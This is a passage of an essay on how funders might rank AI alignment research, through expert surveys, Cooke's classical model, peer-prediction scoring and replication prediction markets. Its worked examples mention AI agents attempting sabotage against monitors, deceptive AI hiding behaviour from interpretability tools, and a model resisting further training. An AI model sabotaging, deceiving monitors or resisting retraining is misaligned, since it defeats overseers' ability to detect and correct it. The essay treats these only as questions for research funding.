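*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks 68 projects in AI security. This field overlaps with alignment when the AI system itself may be the attacker. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5, though they could skip projects, and seven others rated the effort required. Gekker and colleagues then converted the importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4.

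The conversion changed the order. The published means and standard deviations are enough to work out the individual ratings for two of the leading projects:

| Project | Ratings | Plain mean | Converted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI deterrence strategy (1st) | Four 5s, two 4s, two 3s, one 2 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Confidential computing (4th) | Four 5s, seven 4s | 4.36 | 42.73 |

Everyone who rated confidential computing, which protects a model's weights and code while it runs, considered it important. The deterrence strategy still ranks higher because a larger share of its nine raters gave it a 5. This ranking is defensible if the raters had the guide's descriptions in mind, since one vital project may be worth more than several useful ones. If they treated the scale as evenly spaced, the conversion exaggerated their views. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify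 extreme ratings.

They also calculated cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = mean importance / (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Only two projects made the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. An online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness but scored just 8.75 for importance. The formula assumes that all efforts in an area contribute equally, so a project with nine existing competitors loses 90% of its score even if all nine are poor.

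The experts in this ranking and those in the earlier survey do seem to agree that confidential computing is valuable but hard to achieve. In the earlier survey, O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated it 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability. In the newer ranking, its cost-effectiveness was only 0.02.

Other priority-setting exercises do not use scores. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the organisers circulated a draft to conference participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. This is a sensible way to find priorities that a broad group can accept, but it does little to help a funder choose between them.

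### What researchers say in interviews and polls

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, six people chose mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers, although two others spoke against it. Governance research and testing models' outward behaviour had four supporters each.

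The support for testing matches the survey, but the support for interpretability does not. Feature and circuit analysis, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, came 60th in the survey. Four or five of its seven raters agreed that it was important and the others disagreed, so its mean rating was middling. An interview question about the single best direction, by contrast, picks up the enthusiasts but mostly misses the sceptics. Opinion may also have shifted between the interviews and the survey, and McLean warns that his sample was not necessarily representative.

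Experts give a different ranking when asked where more money should go. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15%. Respondents may still have considered technical research important but thought it already had a larger share of the money. One commenter suspected that some respondents had imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one. He also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views.

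Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, polled a panel of researchers and then the public in 2026. CaML announced 15 panellists, but its *What is the alignment community thinking* lists 14. In the public poll, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. The panel was split, with a mean of 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. The panel leaned towards prioritising work to prevent extreme suffering over work on existential risk (1.2), while the public leaned against it (−1.2). Several panellists specialise in animal welfare or extreme suffering, so the gap may reflect whom CaML invited.

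CaML asked the public to spend less than five minutes on 15 polls, or under 20 seconds each. One commenter said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the terms were defined, and asked for questions precise enough for a forecasting site.

### Turning opinions into forecasts

For agent monitoring, a calibrated survey might ask how likely it is that by the end of 2028 an independent test will find a monitor that catches 90% of a frontier model's sabotage attempts while flagging no more than 1% of its harmless actions. Respondents would answer twice, once assuming an extra $10 million and once assuming none. An expert who answers 45% and 30% expects the money to add 15 percentage points. In another area the answers might be 82% and 80%, and a respondent could easily call that area highly tractable even though the money would add only 2 points. Only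 one forecast in each pair can be checked, because the funder either spends the money or doesn't.

Respondents should also give ranges, for example for the share of sabotage attempts that the best monitor will catch. The published ranking should include ranges too. In *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, 42 experts scored research ideas, and the organisers calculated a 95% confidence interval for each idea's priority score. These intervals reflect disagreement between experts, so they don't replace asking each expert how unsure they are.

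Each area also needs raters from outside it. If 53 respondents each rated ten areas, assigned at random from a list of 12, every area would have about 44 raters, close to the number at which Yoshida and colleagues found rankings settled. Organisers could then compare insiders with outsiders, and eventually give more weight to people whose forecasts proved accurate. The list would have to be much shorter, and some answers would be poorly informed, though a short briefing on each area might help.

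Importance is harder to turn into a forecast, because no test in 2028 can measure how much severe harm a monitor would prevent in later systems.

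## How can experts be scored for accuracy when answers come late or never?

To weight experts by accuracy, an organiser needs a record of their accuracy, and nobody has one for judgements about which agendas will make advanced AI safer. An organiser can instead test experts on other questions that have answers, or pay them according to how well they predict one another's answers. Testing has worked fairly well in other fields. Paying for these predictions works in theory, but experts can exploit it, and it can't correct a mistake they all share.

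### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known way of testing experts in 1988. It is usually called the classical model, and it works as follows:

1. The organiser writes seed questions from the experts' own field.
2. For every question, each expert gives three numbers: a low one with a 5% chance that the true value is below it, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
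3. The organiser counts how many true values fell into each bin and calculates a calibration score.
4. The organiser calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

The calibration score starts from the distance between the observed and expected shares:

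distance = 2 × number of seed questions × sum over bins of [observed share × ln(observed share / expected share)]

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would be at least this far off by chance. It is a p-value, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means chance could easily explain the expert's misses, while a score of 0.01 means chance would rarely produce them.

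The information score compares the expert's answer with a flat distribution over a background range. That range covers all the experts' numbers and the true value, plus 10% on each side:

information = average over questions of the sum over bins of [expected share × ln(expected share / bin's share of the background range)]

On a question with a background range of 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56, and one who answers 35, 40 and 45 scores 1.76.

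According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), organisers usually set the cut-off by treating the combined forecast as an extra expert, scoring it on the seed questions, and choosing the value that gives it the highest product.

### Three experts and ten seed questions

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and the cut-off is 0.05.

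| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 50% |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 50% |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.80 | 0.03 | 0% |

C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true values fell outside them, so C gets no weight. B missed more often than A but was more informative, so the two get equal weight.

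The organiser then asks how likely it is that a new monitor will catch at least 90% of an AI agent's sabotage attempts. A says 30%, B says 50% and C says 95%. The plain average is 58%, and the weighted answer is 40%.

Weights based on only ten questions are fragile. If one of the two true values below B's range had been just high enough to fall inside it, B's calibration score would have been 0.71 instead of 0.31, and B's weight would have risen to 69%. More questions help a good deal. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of looking well calibrated on ten questions by missing no more than one. With 30 questions, the chance of missing no more than three is under 1%.

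### Does weighting beat a plain average?

The case for testing experts is strong. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. A plain average of experts' answers gives the inaccurate experts as much weight as the accurate ones.

Researchers disagree more about whether weighting fixes this. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights on the same 33 studies, which had 4 to 21 experts each and covered subjects such as ice sheets and carp in Lake Erie. When the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. Their combined score, calibration times information, was on average 3.36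 times as high.

That comparison favors the weighted forecast because the same questions are used to set the experts' weights and to test the forecast, so lucky answers improve its score. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on about 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. But the average ratio fell from 3.36 to 1.44.

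The weighted forecasts' remaining advantage came from their narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the plain averages but less well calibrated. A funder who is mainly worried about overconfidence may therefore prefer the plain averages.

Weighting can also leave very few experts in the panel. In 14 of the 33 studies, the published scores of the weighted forecast are identical to those of the single best expert, so everyone else probably received a weight of zero. In alignment, the result could then depend on one person's school of thought.

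*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that judging the method by the same product that sets its weights may favour it. This is a fair complaint, but an earlier analysis that Colson and Cooke describe used a neutral measure. The median of the weighted forecast was closer to the truth than that of the plain average in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. These predictions reuse questions from only 62 studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

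The other dispute concerns tests that leave out one seed question at a time. One such analysis of 40 older studies found no significant difference between the methods. Cooke argues that these tests are biased against performance weights, and gives the example of a coin that one expert says lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the analyst tests a combined forecast of 68% heads against the omitted tail.

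Cooke seems right about the bias, though he has an obvious stake in the method. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as other weightings or only slightly worse. Weighting helps mainly when the panel includes a good expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, the average held-out ratio was 1.54 for panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, and 1.14 for the other panels.

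A similar pattern appeared when researchers applied the classical model to AI models instead of people. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that equal averaging was competitive when every AI model was strong but became fragile when the group included noisy ones.

### Seed questions for alignment research

The best seed questions for alignment are probably forecasts of experimental results. An organiser could ask several labs for results they have not yet published, or use replications that are already under way. For example, before Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of their safe and risky answers, an organiser could have asked experts what percentage of the realigned model's answers would be misaligned after further bad training. The answer is a number that arrives within weeks, and experts need some understanding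 of alignment to get close to it.

The field is small, so some experts will have heard the result from a friend or run the experiment themselves. The organiser would need to ask experts whether they already knew the result and drop the answers of those who did.

The questions should also differ from one another. The standard calibration score assumes that they are independent, but an expert with one wrong belief about a model could miss all ten questions about it. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* offers a correction, but spreading the questions over several models, methods and labs would be simpler.

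It isn't clear that alignment research could supply enough questions to separate skill from luck. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter post by a participant in a large forecasting tournament, puts the number needed at around 100. Fewer might be enough when experts answer with ranges, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers, but ten questions are too few to justify ignoring anyone's opinion.

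### Can experts predict which idea will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts on a similar task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and removed the results from the descriptions. They then asked the experts which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

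Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. Each expert judged 6 to 12 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers.

| Who predicted | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
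| Trained model | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained model, full test | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, about what chance would give. The sample is small, so their true accuracy could be between about 34% and 64%. The model got 29 pairs right, but its seven-pair lead could be luck. Luck doesn't explain its result on the full test, since an untrained GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with much smaller models.

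The 60% for the best experts is less encouraging than it looks, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers. If five people guess at random on nine pairs each, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. The experts' agreement was also only slightly above chance. Each expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, but because the majority includes the expert's own vote, five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time.

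This is a problem for performance weighting, because the classical model depends on identifying the good experts on a panel, and there may not have been any on these questions. The experts might have done better with a day per pair, or with questions about their own experiments. There were also too few alignment pairs to draw separate conclusions about alignment.

### From experiments to agendas

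An expert who predicts experimental results well may still judge research agendas poorly. Knowing the model, the test and how similar monitors have done helps an expert forecast that a monitor will catch 90% of sabotage attempts. Judging the agenda behind the monitor also requires estimating whether the method will work on far more capable systems, whether developers will adopt it, and whether undetected sabotage is the danger that matters most. No benchmark in Wen and colleagues' test measured any of these.

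Some of the skill probably carries over. Someone who regularly expects too much from new methods will tend to expect too much from the agendas built on them, and seed questions can expose that. But seed questions can also give the wrong people more influence. Experimentalists will usually beat theorists at predicting experiments. If the organiser then uses weights based on those predictions to compare an experimental agenda with a theoretical one, the experimentalists will decide the comparison, although nobody has tested whether they judge theory better.

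It would be safer to break a research agenda into claims and weight experts by their past accuracy only on claims similar to those they were scored on. If the agenda is to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, one claim might be that the reasoning will still reveal most cheating in next year's models. Experts who predicted the results of similar experiments well deserve more weight on that claim. Equal weights are easier to defend when experts judge how much the agenda would reduce risk if all its claims held.

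An organiser could also test whether skill at seed questions carries over to long-range forecasts. If 40 researchers had forecast in 2023 what the state of alignment would be in 2026, the organiser could give them new seed questions now and check whether those who score well also made better long-range forecasts. A weak correlation would be a good reason to stop weighting experts' judgements of research agendas by their seed-question scores.

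### When nobody will check the answer

Some questions go unanswered only because answering them is expensive. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that the organiser will check the answer. A funder could ask experts to forecast the results of ten replications, run one chosen at random, and pay the experts according to their forecasts for that one. If they didn't know which study would be chosen, they would have a reason to take all ten seriously.

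This doesn't work for a question such as whether an agenda would have prevented a disaster that never happened. Economists have proposed many schemes for such cases, and Lehmann reviews more than 25 of them. They all pay experts according to other experts' answers.

### Peer prediction

The simplest scheme would pay two reviewers when they agree, but this encourages both to say whatever is most common. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed a payment scheme that avoids this problem, which they called peer prediction.

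Suppose half of all proposals are strong, and a reviewer gets a favourable impression of 85% of strong proposals and 45% of weak ones. A reviewer with a favourable impression should then expect a 71% chance that a second reviewer's impression is also favourable. If the first reviewer's impression is unfavourable, the chance that the second's is favourable is 54%.

Each reviewer reports only "favourable" or "unfavourable". The organiser uses the first reviewer's report to forecast the second's, giving a 71% chance of "favourable" if the first report is favourable and 54% if it is unfavourable. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual report. A reviewer with an unfavourable impression still thinks the other will probably be favourable, so paying her for agreement would tempt her to lie. Under peer prediction, her expected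 score is slightly higher if she reports honestly (−0.69) than if she lies (−0.75).

That holds only if she expects the second reviewer to be honest. The organiser must also know the probabilities, all reviewers must accept them, and the proposal's quality must be the only thing their impressions have in common.

If the reviewers agree to always say "favourable", each scores −0.34 every time. Honest reviewers average about −0.63, so the reviewers score higher by ignoring the proposals.

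The scheme can also penalize an expert who knows more than the others, because it rewards repeating an error that most reviewers share. In the Delphi example, only expert E had opened the data file and seen that the answer lengths differed. If E is 90% sure that the next reviewer will miss this and be favourable, E's expected score is −0.43 for reporting "favourable" and −0.63 for reporting honestly.

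In the first experiment on peer prediction that Lehmann reviews, participants soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more honest. Coordination was easy because the game was very simple and participants played it many times. Honesty also took no effort, whereas reviewing a proposal takes hours and a flat fee gives reviewers little reason to spend them. But alignment reviewers also meet repeatedly, often know one another, and could coordinate without discussing it.

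### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score is:

score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share for it) + sum over answers of [actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)]

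The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, using the geometric mean of their predictions. The second part penalizes people for badly predicting the share of people who give each answer.

Suppose 100 researchers say whether an agenda would greatly reduce risk if it succeeded, and predict how many of the others will say yes or no. Forty say yes. The geometric means of the predicted shares are 25% for yes and 70% for no, which need not add up to 100%. The first part of the score is ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47 for yes and ln(0.60 / 0.70) = −0.15 for no. Someone who said yes and predicted 30% yes loses 0.02 for the prediction and scores 0.45. Someone who said no and predicted 10% yes loses 0.31 and scores −0.46.

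Honest answers raise an expert's expected score if people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A researcher who believes in the agenda will then expect more believers than the sceptics do, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. This works only if the group is large and its members start from the same assumptions and expect each other to be honest.

An answer can be surprisingly common and still wrong. If people at one large lab have adopted a mistaken theory and outsiders haven't noticed its spread, the theory's supporters will score well. A group can also raise its scores by misreporting its predictions. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers agree to say yes, while the other 60 say no and predict that 25% will say yes. If the 40 honestly predict 40%, each of them scores 0.28. If they all pretend to expect only 10%, their answer looks more surprisingly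 common and each scores 0.53.

Lehmann found little evidence on whether the formula itself makes people more honest. In most experiments, the organisers told participants that honesty would maximise their score, without explaining how. This produced a small but fairly consistent improvement, but the same promise might have worked without a formula behind it. The scores can also go wrong. In a study of long-term energy forecasts, experts answering one question about oil prices scored well if they predicted a rise of 11–25% or of more than 50%, but got a negative score for predicting 26–50%.

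### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a scheme that is much easier to explain. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

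Karger and colleagues admit that doing no research can also be a stable outcome. In their example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or all say zero without doing any. In either case, nobody gains by switching alone. The outcome without research disappears if the prize is large enough, everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number, and everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the research.

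Karger and colleagues also point out that a forecaster who has found an obscure article should ignore it if the other team won't know about it. They suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Alignment panels will rarely be that big, and only one person may know about an unpublished result.

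In a randomised experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. The organisers told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, another that prizes would depend on how closely they matched a panel of highly accurate forecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. The table gives the median error, scaled so that lower is better and the third group's average is zero.

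| Basis for prizes | Error of the middle forecast | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as paying for accuracy on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. Both did better than the random draw. However, as Lehmann notes, participants had to match a separate panel of skilled forecasters, not another team like their own. The panel's members were competing on accuracy. Nobody can do that on a question that will never resolve, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of the problem.

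In a second study, conducted in the summer of 2020, two real teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of validity, since both teams read the same news and epidemiological models. The forecasts that could be checked were too low. Across both teams, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Just under 379,000 people died in 2020, and almost 317,000 died in 2021 by the end of September.

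Afterwards, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey, and seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at only 15%, but the forecasters had been chosen for their strong records.

In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for the effects of measures to reduce risk. Judging those effects is close to judging research agendas. This is still only a proposal, and none of the tests in Lehmann's review used alignment research.

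For alignment, these schemes may be more useful for spotting good forecasters early than for determining what is true. Lehmann describes a method that scores resolved forecasts against their outcomes and open ones by their closeness to the crowd's forecasts. In data from two past tournaments, it predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their accuracy to date did, though its advantage shrank as more questions resolved. A funder with 15 resolved forecasts and 60 open ones could use it to decide whom to invite to the next panel. The method would still undervalue a forecaster like E, who disagrees with the crowd for a good reason, until the replication results arrive.

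## Can prediction markets score research?

A prediction market can score a research finding if somebody is going to test it. In the social sciences, traders have usually predicted which findings would replicate better than chance, but only a little better than the average of their own survey answers. LessWrong opens markets on popular posts, including alignment posts, but few people trade in them and a vote decides their outcome.

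### How trades become a probability

On a stock exchange, every buyer needs a seller. A market on one alignment paper might attract five people, who could wait days for someone to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule to solve this by having a program that always offers to trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that the rule acts as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a simple scoring rule when there are few.

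Most replication markets use the logarithmic version. The program counts the shares it has sold of each answer, q_i, and calculates:

C(q) = b × ln(sum over answers of exp(q_i / b))

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. Each share pays 1 token if its answer turns out to be right. The current price of a share is:

price of answer i = exp(q_i / b) / (sum over answers of exp(q_i / b))

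The prices always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The organiser chooses b, and a larger b means more money is needed to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet on whether a finding will replicate. C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and the price of a "yes" share is 0.50 tokens. A trader buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4, so the trader pays 28.1 tokens, and the price rises to about 0.62. If the finding replicates, the shares pay 50 tokens and the trader gains 21.9; otherwise, the trader loses the 28.1.

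A trader who wants the highest expected profit keeps buying until the price equals the probability they believe is correct. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ earns b × ln(p′ / p) if the answer is right. This is a logarithmic scoring rule, so it is proper.

Suppose a more sceptical trader then puts the chance of replication at 45%. She buys 70 "no" shares for 32.4 tokens, which lowers the price of "yes" to 0.45. If the replication fails, she gains 37.6 tokens and the earlier trader loses 28.1. The organiser pays the difference of 9.5 tokens, which is the reward for moving the price from 50% to 45%. With two possible answers and a starting price of 50%, the organiser can lose at most b × ln 2, which is 69.3 tokens here.

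### Markets on replications

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were replicating. Camerer and colleagues did the same for experimental economics in 2016 and for social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran markets on Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology studies. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled the data from all four projects.

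The projects recruited researchers through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter. Participants first completed a survey in which they gave the probability that each finding would replicate. They then received tokens to trade with for up to two weeks, and the organisers later converted their winnings into money. Participants could read the original papers and the replication plans. In most projects, a contract paid out if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

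The table counts a price or an average survey answer of at least 50% as a prediction of success. The survey figures cover only people who also traded.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues, 2015 | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
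| Forsell and colleagues, 2019 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| **All** | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The markets were right on 75 of the 103 findings. Always predicting failure would have been right on 53. Overall, traders were too optimistic by about 14 percentage points.

Low prices were much more informative than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the other 72 replicated. The pattern was similar at NeurIPS, where reviewers seemed better at recognising weak papers than at picking the best. But Gordon and colleagues caution that some of the failed replications in the two earliest projects may have missed real effects.

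Traders may also have relied heavily on the original p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated 74% of the time, and the rest replicated 28% of the time. Those percentages imply that predicting success only for the findings with low p-values would also have got about 75 right. Market prices were better at grading the findings, with a 0.58 correlation with the outcomes, compared with 0.46 for the p-value rule. A funder who needed only a yes or no could have used the rule instead of a market. Many alignment papers report no p-value, so traders judging them would often lack this clue.

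### Newer and harder tests

The largest replication markets were part of SCORE, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded to find better ways of assessing research. One team, Replication Markets, collected surveys and ran markets on 3,000 social science papers, while a second team, repliCATS, used panels. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, comparing both sets of forecasts with 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of the papers correctly and the panels 68%, a difference of about two papers.

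Under both methods, a paper that replicated had a 76% chance of getting a higher forecast than one that didn't. In repliCATS's early test on 25 claims, the figure was 94%, which now looks lucky, or at least a poor guide to harder sets of papers. Another SCORE team ran markets with bots as traders instead of people. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), neither these markets nor two other automated methods predicted replications consistently.

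Two smaller projects also had modest results. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues compared their panels with markets run by another team. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied classic findings in social psychology and decision-making. The table shows how many predictions were correct.

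| Test | Findings | Market | Survey | Always predicting the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pooled projects | 103 | 75 | 68 | 53 |
| Covid-19 preprints | 29 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Classic findings | 28 | 18 | 18 | 16 |

In the two newer tests, the markets got only one or two more findings right than someone would have by expecting every finding to replicate. This comparison is slightly unfair to the markets because it ignores how confident the traders were. Among the classic findings, prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43, though the 95% interval ran from 0.07 to 0.69.

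The organisers of the Covid markets set the opening prices from the original p-values. The opening prices were correct for 22 of the 29 claims, and the final prices were correct for 20. The difference could be luck, but trading evidently did not help much.

All of these markets concerned published findings. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* tested whether 39 participants could forecast the results of 22 new hypotheses in another DARPA programme, and found little evidence that they could. The sample was small and the predictions involved less familiar statistics. But the participants also had no earlier result to go on, like people who judge proposals for alignment research. Wen and colleagues' experts had a similarly hard task, guessing which of two AI methods had worked better, and did no better than chance.

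### Do markets beat surveys and polls?

In the pooled data, markets and surveys gave the same verdict on 92 of the 103 findings. On the other 11, the markets were right nine times. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that markets are more accurate.

Gordon and colleagues found a clearer difference in the average absolute error, which was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys. But absolute error rewards exaggerated forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than the survey averages. When they rounded each person's survey answer to yes or no and used the share of yes answers as the forecast, the surveys' error fell to 0.39, which removed most of the markets' advantage without any trading.

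The Brier score is a fairer measure because it is a proper scoring rule. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.188 for its market and 0.202 for a survey of the same people. For the classic findings, Chandrashekar and colleagues report 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. The market had the better (lower) score both times, but neither difference was statistically significant.

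In these projects, participants always answered the survey before they traded. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the prospect of trading may have improved the survey answers, and recommend randomising the order. The survey may also have helped the markets, since everyone had considered each finding before trading.

The best comparison of markets and polls comes from forecasts of world events. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or to state probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. Participants forecast 261 events over two seasons, and market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers in both.

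The team polls beat the markets, though, when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then recalibrated the result. Recalibration often means moving an average away from 50%, because each person has only part of the evidence and so answers too cautiously. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% into 84%. The teams had up to 15 members, according to the Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

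The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, which is when a research funder would want an answer. But a new alignment panel has no track record for setting weights or choosing a recalibration formula, so its organiser would have to use the simple average, which was less accurate than the market. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) also points out that this comparison did not use elite forecasters, so its results may not apply to a panel of people with excellent records.

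An organiser can use both a market and a survey. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked the same people to trade on geopolitical events and to report their beliefs. Combining the prices with the reports gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the traders evidently knew things that their trades did not fully reflect. A funder who has paid for a market might as well add a survey, though adding a market to a survey will probably help less.

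### The markets on LessWrong's review

When a LessWrong post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on whether the post will finish in the top fifty of the site's annual review. The markets are on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana, and each opens at 14%. A forum post, *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, found that 364 posts from 2024 had reached 100 karma. If all the top fifty came from this group, they would make up about 14% of it.

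The opening price depends only on a post's karma. The forum post's writer therefore looked for markets still at 14% and bet against posts that voters probably wouldn't want to reread, such as an announcement of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death, a fundraising appeal and April Fools' jokes. A contract that paid 100 mana if the post missed the top fifty cost about 86 mana. The writer found many such markets where nobody had traded.

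Markets on alignment posts may attract very little trading. Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty* concerned a survey of the whole field, but one snapshot of the page lists a single trader, a volume of 10 mana and a price of 24%. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of LessWrong's markets, includes several with five to nine traders, though most of those markets concern posts that are not about alignment.

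There seems to be no published study of how accurate the review markets are. Such a study should leave out markets without trades, which will look well calibrated if about 14% of their posts make the top fifty, but contain no information about any particular post. The other markets need to beat a forecaster who always predicts 14%. If 14% of the posts succeeded, that forecaster would get a low Brier score, about 0.12, without knowing anything about alignment.

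Accurate prices still wouldn't measure quality. The same writer thought a list of 45 interpretability projects from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, was good and useful to the right reader but obviously wouldn't make the top fifty. A trader who agreed would sell, and the price would fall even though nobody thought less of the work.

The markets have one advantage over karma. A trader who expects people to notice a post's weaknesses before the vote can lower the price immediately, while the karma still reflects readers' first impressions.

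### What should a contract pay out on?

Suppose a funder wants a market on Rao and colleagues' first finding, that a realigned model resists further bad training. It could choose any of these resolution criteria:

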